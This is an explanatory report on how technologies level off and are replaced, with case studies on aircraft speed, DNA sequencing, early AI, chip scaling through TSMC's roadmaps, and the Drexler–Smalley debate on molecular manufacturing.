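In markets with more competing techniques, the jumps were smaller and the waits longer. Sood and colleagues had expected competition either to speed progress, if rivals mainly spurred one another on, or to slow it, if they mainly divided a limited supply of money and researchers. The result fits the second explanation. More candidates may therefore improve the odds that one succeeds but slow each of them down.

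### Steady trends and accelerating ones

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues studied cost instead of performance. They collected 62 cost series, each 10 to 39 years long, covering chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products such as beer. For each past date, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and compared the forecasts with later costs.

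Two simple rules forecast costs well. One is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The other is Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, as Hirschmann described for aircraft factories. Wright's law was slightly more accurate, but the two were close because production nearly always grew exponentially. If each doubling of production cuts cost by 20% and production doubles every three years, cost falls by about 7% a year, and both rules give the same forecast. The forecasts would differ only if production stopped growing at its usual rate, which rarely happened in the data. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), confirmed that Wright's law is only slightly more accurate and that the two usually err in the same direction.

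None of the six formulas has a ceiling, so the study doesn't test whether techniques level off. It shows that steady exponential improvement is common well outside computing, but not how much of that improvement came from successor techniques. A series labelled "transistor", for example, records the falling cost of transistors regardless of which manufacturing methods produced them.

Longer forecasts give weak evidence of levelling off. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast. Few of their series were long enough for this test, and other samples suggest the opposite. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a comparison for six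 energy technologies in which both experts and formulas tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

Kurzweil claims that progress is faster than a steady exponential. The best evidence for this comes from *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011), which examined six measures: storage density, bandwidth, calculating speed, and the cost-adjusted version of each. Five of the series begin in the nineteenth century. All six contain only record performances, so they follow the best technique of the day, which for storage ranged from punch cards to optical discs.

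They fitted the curve

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the curve's position and speed. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year. With λ at −0.1, for instance, a doubling time of three years would shrink to zero in about 43 years. Performance would then be infinite, so the curve must fail before that date. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, which rules out a single steady exponential.

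However, two steady exponentials joined at a break fitted five of the six series slightly better than this curve did. In that model, progress sped up once and then continued at a new constant rate. The economist William Nordhaus had already found such a break in computing speed around the Second World War. Kurzweil's own formula, in which the growth rate rises exponentially, was also a plausible fit, and the differences were too small to show which model was right. Information technology clearly improved faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but the data don't show whether it was still accelerating at the end.

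### Aircraft speed

In April 1939 a German Messerschmitt Me 209 set a speed record of 755 km/h with a piston engine and a propeller. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, because shock waves form on the blades and increase drag. The turbojet avoids this problem by slowing the incoming air in an inlet before compressing it, burning fuel in it and expelling it as a jet. A British Gloster Meteor raised the record to 975 km/h in November 1945, and later jets more than tripled that speed.

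The last of these records dates from 28 July 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 reconnaissance aircraft flew at 3,529 km/h, or 3.3 times the speed of sound. The record still stood 40 years later, according to Air & Space's *The Fastest Jet Flight in History*, and nearly 50 years later, according to Aero Corner's *The Fastest Aircraft in the World*. The plateau began before 1976, since the SR-71 first flew in 1964.

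Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is only partly right to attribute this last record to ramjets, which have no compressor and rely on forward speed alone to compress the air. The SR-71's engine was a turbojet, but at high speed it diverted some of the air around its core and so worked partly like a ramjet.

The turbojet's limit is mostly a matter of heat. Air that an inlet slows from Mach number M almost to a standstill warms up to roughly

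T = T₀(1 + 0.2M²)

where T₀ is the absolute temperature of the air outside. At the SR-71's altitude of about 80,000 feet, T₀ is around 221 kelvin, or −52 °C. At Mach 3.3 the air therefore reaches the compressor at about 430 °C, close to the highest temperature that the engine's operators allowed. At Mach 5 it would arrive at over 1,000 °C. Hotter air also leaves less room to add heat by burning fuel before the turbine overheats.

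But a plane with another kind of engine, the rocket-powered X-15A-2, had already flown twice as fast as the SR-71. Aerospaceweb's *Aircraft Speed Records* lists its flight at 7,274 km/h in October 1967, nine years before the SR-71's record. A bomber carried the X-15 into the air, and official records separate such aircraft from those that take off by themselves, as Air & Space's *Who holds the altitude record for an airplane?* explains for altitude. Another candidate is the scramjet, a ramjet in which the air stays supersonic while the fuel burns. In 2013 the uncrewed X-51A flew on one at Mach 5.1 for about 210 seconds.

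Physical limits explain why turbojets stopped getting faster, but not why no faster crewed aircraft replaced the SR-71. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to a lack of economic or regulatory will, though it presents the explanation only as the author's personal understanding. The history of the period supports it. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's reconnaissance work. Only two airlines flew Concorde, which cruised at about Mach 2, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Drag and heating do make extra speed expensive, but airlines were unwilling to pay even for speeds that engineers had already achieved, and bought aircraft that used less fuel instead.

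### DNA sequencing

The cost of reading DNA shows what happens when a successor is ready before the old technique stalls. The biochemist Frederick Sanger introduced the older method in 1977. It makes copies of a DNA fragment, each stopping at a different point, then sorts the copies by length and reads the last chemical letter of each. By the time of the Human Genome Project, machines did this in thin tubes that each handled one fragment at a time.

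The newer methods attach millions of DNA fragments to a surface and copy them all at once. In the version that came to dominate, each added letter glows in a colour that identifies it, and a camera records the whole surface after every step. This spreads the cost of each step over millions of fragments. Researchers developed the main ideas in the 1990s, and companies began selling machines in 2005 and 2006.

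According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in September 2001 to $7 million in October 2007, or about 35% a year. The Sanger method was therefore still improving quickly when the institute's sequencing centres began to replace it. The cost then fell about 83% a year, to about $21,000 in January 2011. Progress slowed between January 2012 and January 2015, when the cost fell only about 20% a year, from about $7,700 to $4,000, before newer machines brought it down again.

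Farmer and Lafond found an average fall of 0.84 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 57% a year, the fastest of any technology in their data. The yearly variation was almost as large as the average, as one would expect if much of the decline came from a new technique suddenly replacing an old one.

Demand, funding and the old method's results all helped the new machines. Biologists and medical researchers already wanted far more sequencing than they could afford, and from 2004 the institute funded work aimed at a $1,000 genome. At first the new machines read only very short fragments, which are hard to assemble from scratch, but researchers could match the fragments against the human genome that the Sanger method had already produced.

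### Expert systems and neural networks

In 1980s AI, a successor took much longer to arrive. Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies hundreds or thousands of if–then rules taken from human specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check and complete customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

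Expert systems became harder to improve as they grew. Specialists couldn't always put what they knew into rules, new rules interacted with old ones in unexpected ways, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and funding for AI shrank over the following years.

Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, already existed as a candidate successor. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to work out how each weight should change. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten postcodes, and banks later used similar networks to read cheques. Wider success came only after 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a contest in recognising objects in photographs with an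 error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet was recognisably a descendant of LeCun's network, and the main difference was scale. The 1989 network had about 10,000 weights and was trained on fewer than 10,000 images, while AlexNet had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million images. AlexNet's designers also had better training methods, but nobody could have trained it in 1989 at a reasonable cost. It ran on graphics processors that manufacturers had developed mainly for video games, and its images came largely from the internet, so the technique could not reach this scale until other industries had supplied the hardware and data.

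The gap of about 25 years depends on how one defines the capability. AI as a whole progressed during that time, as statistical methods improved speech recognition and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlexNet didn't directly replace expert systems, because it recognised photographs, while they applied specialist knowledge. A successor for applying specialist knowledge came only when language models became useful, well after 2012.

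### What separated the cases

| Change of technique | Candidate in the laboratory | Who paid for development | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller to jet | Engines ran in 1937 | Governments preparing for war | 6 years between official records |
| Turbojet to something faster | Rocket aircraft in the 1960s, scramjets later | Nobody, for a crewed aircraft in regular service | 50 years so far |
| Sanger to parallel sequencing | 1990s | Research funders and investors | None |
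| Expert systems to neural networks | 1980s | Few backers at first, technology companies after 2012 | About 25 years |

In all four rows, a candidate successor existed early, so a lack of candidates can't explain the long waits. Sequencing and aircraft speed differ mainly in demand. Laboratories had plenty of use for cheaper sequencing, while few customers needed a faster aircraft enough to cover its cost. Neural networks had potential customers, but there wasn't enough computing power or data to serve most of them. More money would have helped somewhat in 1990, but the chips available in 2012 didn't exist yet.

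Kurzweil's premise is that pressure for a replacement grows as a technique nears its limits. Sequencing fits this only loosely, because the replacement came while the old method was still improving fast. Aircraft don't fit it, because their limit was obvious but pressure for a replacement never grew.

### The missing failures

Four cases can show what may go wrong but not how often it does. Larger collections have selection bias, meaning that the way people choose examples affects the answer. Suppose that techniques in 100 fields level off and that a successor arrives half the time. After three rounds, only 12 or 13 fields will have had a successor every time. A historian who studies only the fields that are still advancing will find that a successor always arrived, although the true rate was one in two.

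Lists of successions are especially prone to selection bias, because a field gets onto such a list by having had several successions. That is why computing is the standard example. The 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues has the same problem, since it covers only information technology, the field that first gave people the idea of acceleration.

Broader databases reduce the bias without removing it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. This suited their purpose of forecasting technologies that are improving, but it removed about a fifth of the sample and many of the cases that matter most here. Coal wasn't among the 66, but they note that its price after inflation was about the same as in 1890. The 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues kept technologies whether or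 not they improved, but it required at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data, so it could not include techniques that failed before they reached the market or soon afterwards.

The choice of measure can introduce the same bias. Aviation looks stagnant if one plots speed and successful if one plots fuel use per passenger. Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that kept improving.

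A fair sample would start with a list of capabilities from a past date, such as 1960, chosen without regard to later progress. It would include aircraft speed, nuclear power, batteries and antibiotics as well as computing, each with a measure fixed at the start. For every technique that levelled off, researchers would record which candidates existed to replace it, what people spent on them, how long a successor took to arrive and how far it raised the limit. Waits that haven't ended would stay in the sample, so aircraft speed would count as a wait of at least 50 years.

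Lists of promising technologies published in advance are the nearest existing substitute for a full record of successes and failures, because their compilers could not know which technologies would succeed. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked the predictions of MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and found them poor. The magazine favors recent scientific advances, so its lists can't be used to estimate a general failure rate. But they include the candidates that disappointed, which histories of successful technologies tend to leave out.

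## Computer chips: what happened when transistors stopped getting easier to shrink

Computer chips are the most successful nanotechnology so far. Nanotechnology usually means structures smaller than 100 nanometres, and chipmakers passed that size in the early 2000s. They make billions of transistors at a time by printing patterns with light and etching them with chemicals, rather than by placing single atoms. The original way of improving chips stopped working around 2005, and engineers have since kept chips improving with a series of narrower techniques. Kurzweil counted the integrated circuit as one technique and expected it to reach its limit by 2019.

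### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, plotted the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. That number had been doubling every year, and he predicted it would grow from about 64 in 1965 to about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. Moore's law is therefore about the number and cost of components, not their speed.

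Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, explained why smaller transistors were also better. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow through a channel in the silicon below. A thin insulator separates the gate from the silicon. The IBM researchers proposed dividing the voltage and every dimension, including the insulator's thickness, by the same factor, κ. They tested this with κ = 5, shortening the channel from 5 micrometres to 1 and thinning the insulator from 100 nanometres to 20. With the graph's axes rescaled by five, the small transistor's measured behaviour closely matched the large one's.

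The benefit follows in four steps:

1. The gate's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch, is proportional to its area divided by the insulator's thickness. It falls by κ²/κ = κ.
2. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by κ × κ² = κ³.
3. The smaller transistor can switch κ times as often, so its power falls by κ³/κ = κ².
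4. Its area also falls by κ², so the power per unit of chip area stays the same.

Each generation of chips typically had κ = 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors per unit area. The table shows how a chip changes over one generation with and without the fall in voltage.

| Multiplied by | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
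| Energy per switch | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

In the first column, a chip does 2.8 times as much work for the same power. In the second, where the voltage doesn't fall, it produces twice as much heat from the same area, and five such generations would multiply the heat by 32. Even at a fixed clock speed, power per area rises by 40%, so a designer can't switch all the extra transistors at full speed.

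### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the current drops steeply but never reaches zero, and the remaining current is called leakage. At room temperature, changing this current tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, however small the transistor is. In the 1974 experiment, the threshold fell from about 2 volts to 0.4. Lowering it further to 0.2 volts would multiply leakage by about 2,000, even in an ideal transistor.

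Dennard and colleagues pointed out this exception, but it hardly mattered while thresholds were high and chips held a few thousand transistors. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, describes how it became a problem for the industry. Chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, then lowered it in step with transistor size until the 130-nanometre generation of about 2001. After that it fell slowly, if at all. Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold makes a transistor slower, while lowering both makes it leak. The paper cites Nose and Sakurai, who showed that a chip uses the least energy for a given speed when leakage is about 30% of the power that switching uses, so designers now deliberately accept some leakage.

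Chips were also already producing about as much heat as designers could allow. Power per area had risen thirtyfold since the mid-1980s, mainly because designers had raised clock speeds faster than transistors were improving. Clock speeds rose 34% a year, from about 5 megahertz in the first IBM PC in 1981 to 3.8 gigahertz in Intel's fastest Pentium 4 in 2004. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor peaked at 6.2 gigahertz, an increase of about 2.5% a year since 2004.

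Chipmakers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. Two cores at half speed can do the same work as one at full speed with less energy, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. But steps that must run one after another limit how much a program can gain from extra cores, a constraint known as Amdahl's law. The limit is much weaker for programs that apply the same operation to large amounts of data, and neural networks turned out to be an ideal case.

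### The techniques that followed

The first of the new techniques, strained silicon, went into production at Intel in 2003. Smaller transistors needed more impurities, which scatter moving charges and slow them down. Intel's engineers stretched the crystal in one kind of transistor and squeezed it in the other, which let charges move more easily. This raised the current by roughly 10 to 25% without shrinking the transistors.

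The gate insulator was the next obstacle. Shape of Code's *dennard scaling a necessary condition for moores law* (2026) puts its minimum thickness at about seven atoms, below which significant numbers of electrons leak through. In 2007 Intel replaced most of the silicon dioxide in the insulator with a hafnium-based material that has a higher dielectric constant ("high-k"), so it stores more charge at the same thickness. Three nanometres of a material with five times the dielectric constant of silicon dioxide has the same effect on the channel as 0.6 nanometres of silicon dioxide. Intel also changed the gate from silicon to metal, which works better with the new insulator. Leakage through the gate fell more than tenfold.

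Shorter channels caused another kind of leakage. A gate on top of the silicon has little control over current flowing deeper down. The FinFET solves this by raising the channel into a thin vertical fin, so that the gate covers three sides. Intel introduced it in 2011 and said it used half the power of the previous generation at the same performance. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had built FinFETs in the late 1990s, so a successor was again available long before the industry adopted it.

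Printing the patterns was becoming harder as well. The smallest feature that a lens can print in one exposure is roughly

size = k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is about 0.3 in good conditions. With ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, this gives 43 nanometres. For finer patterns, factories exposed the same layer two, three or four times with slightly shifted masks, at extra cost each time. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which brings the limit down to about 12, even with a lower NA of 0.33. The machines make this light by hitting some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, and they direct it with mirrors in a vacuum, because air and glass absorb it. Researchers in Japan printed the first EUV patterns in the mid-1980s, but chips made this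 way reached phones only around 2019. Repeated exposures kept the industry going during the wait.

Fins in turn became too thin to make uniformly, and the gate still left their underside uncovered. In gate-all-around transistors, the channel is a stack of horizontal silicon sheets, each about 5 nanometres thick, and the gate wraps completely around each sheet. Samsung began producing these transistors in 2022. The Taiwanese company TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, followed in late 2025 with its N2 process, which it said was 10 to 15% faster than the previous process or used 25 to 30% less power. Process names such as "2 nanometre" no longer describe any dimension. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) gives the spacing of the finest wires at that generation as about 21 nanometres.

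Signal and power wires used to share the layers above the transistors, where thin wires waste energy as heat and take up space. To reduce these problems, chipmakers can now thin the wafer and run the power wires along its back. Intel's 18A process combines this with gate-all-around transistors, and chips made with it are already in laptops, according to Lapedus in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. Samsung reports 8% more speed or 15% less power from the change, according to 권 (2026) in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*.

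Stacked transistors are still in the laboratory. Every logic circuit needs two complementary kinds of transistor, which now sit side by side. Placing one on top of the other could save up to half the area, though the wiring needed to reach the lower one uses some of the space saved. TSMC, Intel and Samsung have all shown working examples, but TSMC's published roadmap does not include them before 2030.

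Manufacturers can also increase computing power without shrinking transistors, by packaging several chips together. A lithography machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once, which limits the size of a single chip. Manufacturers therefore mount several chips side by side on a shared base with dense wiring, next to stacks of memory. TSMC is producing packages 5.5 times the size of the exposure field and plans one 14 times the size of the field for 2028, with room for about ten large processors and 20 memory stacks (TSMC, 2026). Packaging does little to make each transistor cheaper or more efficient.

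The usual explanation for the long run of progress is that chipmakers treated Moore's law as a target, which made it self-fulfilling. A rival explanation is technology jumping, in which companies move to a new technique when the current one approaches its inflection point. Technology jumping also requires chips, complete computers and the number of users to grow exponentially together, since a lag in any one would hold back the others. Andy Grove, who ran Intel until 1998, looked for new technologies that did a job ten times better as a sign to prepare a jump.

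This history only partly supports the idea of jumping from one S-curve to the next. Except for the drop in gate leakage, none of the changes since 2003 brought a tenfold improvement, and few were jumps. A modern transistor still has a high-k insulator and a metal gate, though they now wrap around sheets of silicon instead of lying on top. Engineers mostly added techniques to silicon chips rather than replacing the silicon. Kurzweil's preferred successor, a three-dimensional circuit of carbon nanotubes, has not reached mass production, although the industry has started stacking silicon.

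### Production and plans in late 2026

Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported in November that 70% of the chips made with Intel's 18A process now work. TSMC's next full generation, A14, will enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*. Samsung plans its equivalent for 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists the gains that TSMC promises:

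| Process | Compared with | More speed, or | Less power | More density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 (power from the back) | N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | 7–10% | 2026–27 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% | 8–10% | 2–3% (logic only) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 10–15% | 25–30% | 20% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | not published | not published | 6% | 2029 |

N2P is an improved version of N2. Customers can have the extra speed or the lower power, but not both in full. Over the three years or so from N2 to A14, density will rise by 20%, whereas doubling every two years would have made it 2.8 times as high. The energy needed for a given task will fall by 25 to 30%, compared with 65% in a single generation of Dennard scaling.

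TSMC now also has separate plans for different customers. It offers phone and laptop makers a small improvement every year. A16 and its successor A12, due in 2029, are for AI and other high-performance chips. A16 needs extra design work that is worthwhile mainly for large, high-power chips, and IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) reports that only AI companies currently want it and that Nvidia is expected to be the first customer.

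### Machines, factories and the price of a transistor

The newest EUV machines have a numerical aperture of 0.55, up from 0.33, which reduces the smallest feature they can print from about 12 nanometres to about 7. Each costs close to $380 million, two to three times as much as the older machines, and can expose only half the area at once. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using the new machines for some layers of its laptop processors. TSMC plans to do without them through 2029.

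Both choices can make sense. Cutress cites an estimate that one exposure on the new machine costs about two and a half times as much as one on the old, so it saves money only if it replaces at least three old exposures. By that reckoning, the new machine won't be worth using for most layers until around 2030. Intel doesn't need it for 18A either, but wants its engineers to gain experience before later processes depend on it.

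Factories have become more expensive too. Under Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A leading factory cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s, and TSMC budgeted more than $65 billion for its first three in Arizona, or about $22 billion each. At that rate, costs doubled every six or seven years, more slowly than Rock's law predicts, though the factories differ in size. Even so, the number of companies making the most advanced chips has fallen from more than twenty around 2001 to just three, TSMC, Samsung and Intel. With so few companies left, a delay at one of them matters more, and customers have fewer alternatives.

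The cost per transistor fell for decades because each generation fitted many more transistors onto a wafer that cost only slightly more. It stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation, around 2012, according to figures Milind Shah of Google presented in 2023. If density rises by 20% and a wafer also costs 20% more, the cost per transistor stays the same. Design & Reuse's *TSMC's roadmap shows most chipmakers moving from 2nm straight to A14* mentions reports that wafer prices may rise by as much as 20% in 2027 alone. Buyers would pay that increase even though part of it would reflect strong demand for AI chips rather than production costs.

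### Curves that bent and curves that kept rising

| Measure | Earlier pace | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | Doubled every 2 years, 1971–2020 | Doubled every 2 years, 2020–2024 |
| Transistors per piece of silicon | Doubled every 2 years, 1971–2020 | Doubled every 4 years, 2020–2024 |
| Clock speed | Up 34% a year, 1981–2004 | Up 2.5% a year, 2004–2024 |
| Area of a memory cell | Down 20% a year, 2005–2020 | Down 3% a year, 2020–2028 (planned) |
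| Cost per transistor | Fell steadily until about 2012 | Roughly flat |

The first two rows follow the largest chips from Intel's 4004 of 1971, with 2,300 transistors, to Nvidia's A100 of 2020, with 54 billion, and B200 of 2024, with 208 billion. The B200 packages together two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each, so Moore's law seems to hold if one counts transistors per package but not per piece of silicon.

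Even before 2005, the rise was less smooth than a straight line on a logarithmic graph suggests. The transistor density of Intel's processors between 1959 and 2013 fits a series of S-curves, each of which raised density at least tenfold.

The memory cells in the fourth row store data on the processor itself. Each uses six transistors that must match closely, and random differences between very small transistors make the cell unreliable. The cell's area has stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres since 2020, according to *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026), a Chinese news report from 快科技, while logic circuits have kept shrinking. TSMC's A14 process should bring the area below 0.017 in 2028. That would end the plateau, but a 19% reduction in eight years is very small compared with the past. The slow progress matters for AI because a chip with too little memory of its own needs extra time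 and energy to fetch data from elsewhere.

AI computing itself kept improving quickly. Epoch AI has estimated that the operations per second one can buy for a dollar rise by about 30% a year. Progress per watt is easy to follow in Nvidia's specifications, which give theoretical peak rates that real programs rarely reach:

| Chip | Power (watts) | 16-bit operations per second per watt | At the lowest precision offered |
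|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 300 | 0.42 trillion | 0.42 trillion (16-bit) |
| A100 (2020) | 400 | 0.78 trillion | 0.78 trillion (16-bit) |
| H100 (2022) | 700 | 1.4 trillion | 2.8 trillion (8-bit) |
| B200 (2024) | 1,000 | 2.25 trillion | 9 trillion (4-bit) |

All the figures are for floating-point numbers, which most AI models use. Efficiency rose by 27% a year at a fixed precision of 16 bits, and by 55% a year including the move to shorter numbers. The B200's headline speed is 72 times the V100's. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 4, using more electricity for a factor of 3.3, and everything else, including better transistors, for a factor of 5.4.

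### Specialised design and shorter numbers

In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, gave a similar breakdown of the thousandfold rise in the peak speed of the company's chips on AI calculations from 2012 to 2022. He attributed a factor of 16 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to more complex instructions, 2.5 to better manufacturing and 2 to skipping zeros in the model's weights. The last factor applies only to models with zeros in a suitable pattern, so many users never get it. Manufacturing's direct share was small, but it also supplied the extra transistors needed to combine the other improvements on one chip.

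A processor spends energy fetching and decoding every instruction, so complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic each time. Dally estimates that this overhead is about twenty times the energy of the arithmetic when an instruction multiplies and adds one pair of 16-bit numbers, but only about 22% of it when an instruction multiplies two small matrices. Total energy per operation falls from about 21 times the energy of the arithmetic alone to 1.22 times, a 17-fold improvement. Removing the remaining overhead would improve efficiency by only another factor of 1.22, so this technique is close to its limit.

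Shorter numbers save energy because the chip moves fewer bits and its multipliers can be much smaller. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so multiplying two such numbers takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-digit products. The 4-bit numbers Nvidia uses have two significant digits, which reduces this to four products. Neural networks still work despite the coarse rounding because they add up many products, whose errors partly cancel, and because small groups of numbers share a scaling factor that keeps them in a useful range.

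This technique is limited because four bits can represent only 16 values and can be halved only twice more, to two bits and then one. AI chips went through three halvings between 2012 and 2024, or one every four years. At that pace the last two would be finished by about 2032, and models may not work well with one-bit numbers throughout. Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic in 2025 and nearly matched the accuracy of 8-bit training, but they kept some layers at higher precision. Microsoft researchers have built language models whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, though the other numbers in the calculation need more bits. Once precision stops falling, growth in efficiency would slow towards the 27% a year in the 16-bit column, and perhaps below it, because complex instructions can add little more.

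### The remaining physical limits

The 60-millivolt rule still applies to every transistor in mass production, which is why supply voltages remain around 0.7 volts. Cooling chips far below room temperature would relax it, but refrigeration uses energy too. Copper wires conduct worse as they get thinner, because electrons collide more often with the wires' surfaces. When chips or transistors are stacked, the same cooling surface has to remove more heat.

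EUV lithography also produces random errors. A photon of EUV light carries about 14 times as much energy as one at 193 nanometres, so the same dose contains far fewer photons. Smaller features also receive fewer photons, and chance variations in the photon count can leave a gap in a wire or join two wires. A larger dose reduces the errors but slows the machine, which raises the cost of every wafer.

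None of these limits is the final one for computing. Thermodynamics sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and transistors use thousands of times more. Silicon chips can't reach this minimum, because they need a reliable voltage and have to charge their wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient at 4-bit arithmetic than they were then. The estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on how short the wires can be and how low the voltage can go. At 27% a year, that improvement would take about 22 years.

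## Molecular nanotechnology: the obstacles and the techniques tried so far

Chip factories control the position of a transistor to within a few nanometres, but they don't control where individual atoms go. Molecular manufacturing is a proposal to build products with machines that put each molecule or atom in a chosen place. Kurzweil expected such machines in the 2020s. Nobody has built one yet, although several techniques can do part of the job.

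### The proposal

The idea goes back to a talk by the physicist Richard Feynman in December 1959. In the printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he argued that the laws of physics allow people to arrange atoms one by one. He suggested starting with remote-controlled hands a quarter of normal size, which would build hands a sixteenth of normal size, and so on. He also foresaw that very small things would stick together, so a tiny machine might have trouble letting go of a part.

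The engineer K. Eric Drexler turned this into a research programme. His first paper on it, in 1981, proposed designing proteins as parts for early molecular machines. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced the "assembler", a device that "will be able to bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded). His 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* described a desktop factory in which conveyors bring small molecules to mechanical arms.

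The arms would work by mechanosynthesis, in which a machine causes a chemical reaction by pressing molecules together at a chosen spot. In one of Drexler's designs, a tool pushes the carbon it carries against the workpiece until a bond forms between them. The tool then twists by 90 degrees to break one of its two remaining bonds to the carbon, and pulls away to break the other.

*Nanosystems* sets targets of more than a million operations a second for each device and under 10,000 seconds (less than three hours) to make a one-kilogram product. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single device adding a million atoms a second would need 1.6 trillion years to build it. To finish in 10,000 seconds, a factory would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the devices would have to help build more of themselves. Reaching that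 number from one device would take about 52 doublings.

### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he argued that a chemical reaction involves five to 15 atoms in a space about a nanometre across, and that a machine would have to control all of them. It would need a finger for each atom, but the fingers are also made of atoms and wouldn't all fit, which Smalley called the fat fingers problem. He also described a sticky fingers problem, which Feynman had foreseen. The atom being moved would bond to the finger, so the machine often couldn't release it in the right place.

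Drexler answered in open letters, and the two men then debated in a chemistry magazine. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their four letters. Drexler replied that no proposal had included such fingers. The atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to hold the molecule and aim it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), which takes Drexler's side, added that many reactions involve just two reactants, so one can sit on a surface while a single tip carries the other. Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had already joined a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom in this way, showing that the fat fingers problem can be avoided.

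The sticky fingers problem needs a different answer, because tools do stick. Whether a tool lets go depends on which bond breaks first when it pulls away. Freitas and Merkle pointed to the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins in living cells by adding one building block after another without getting stuck. Sticking therefore isn't a universal obstacle, though this doesn't prove that a machine could build diamond or silicon.

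Smalley then argued instead that if assemblers worked like enzymes, as Drexler had suggested, they would need water and so could not make silicon crystals or steel. Drexler answered that his factory contained no enzymes. The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* adds that many enzymes work outside water, as Alexander Klibanov's research had shown since 1984. In a June 2004 letter, reported in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry requires water.

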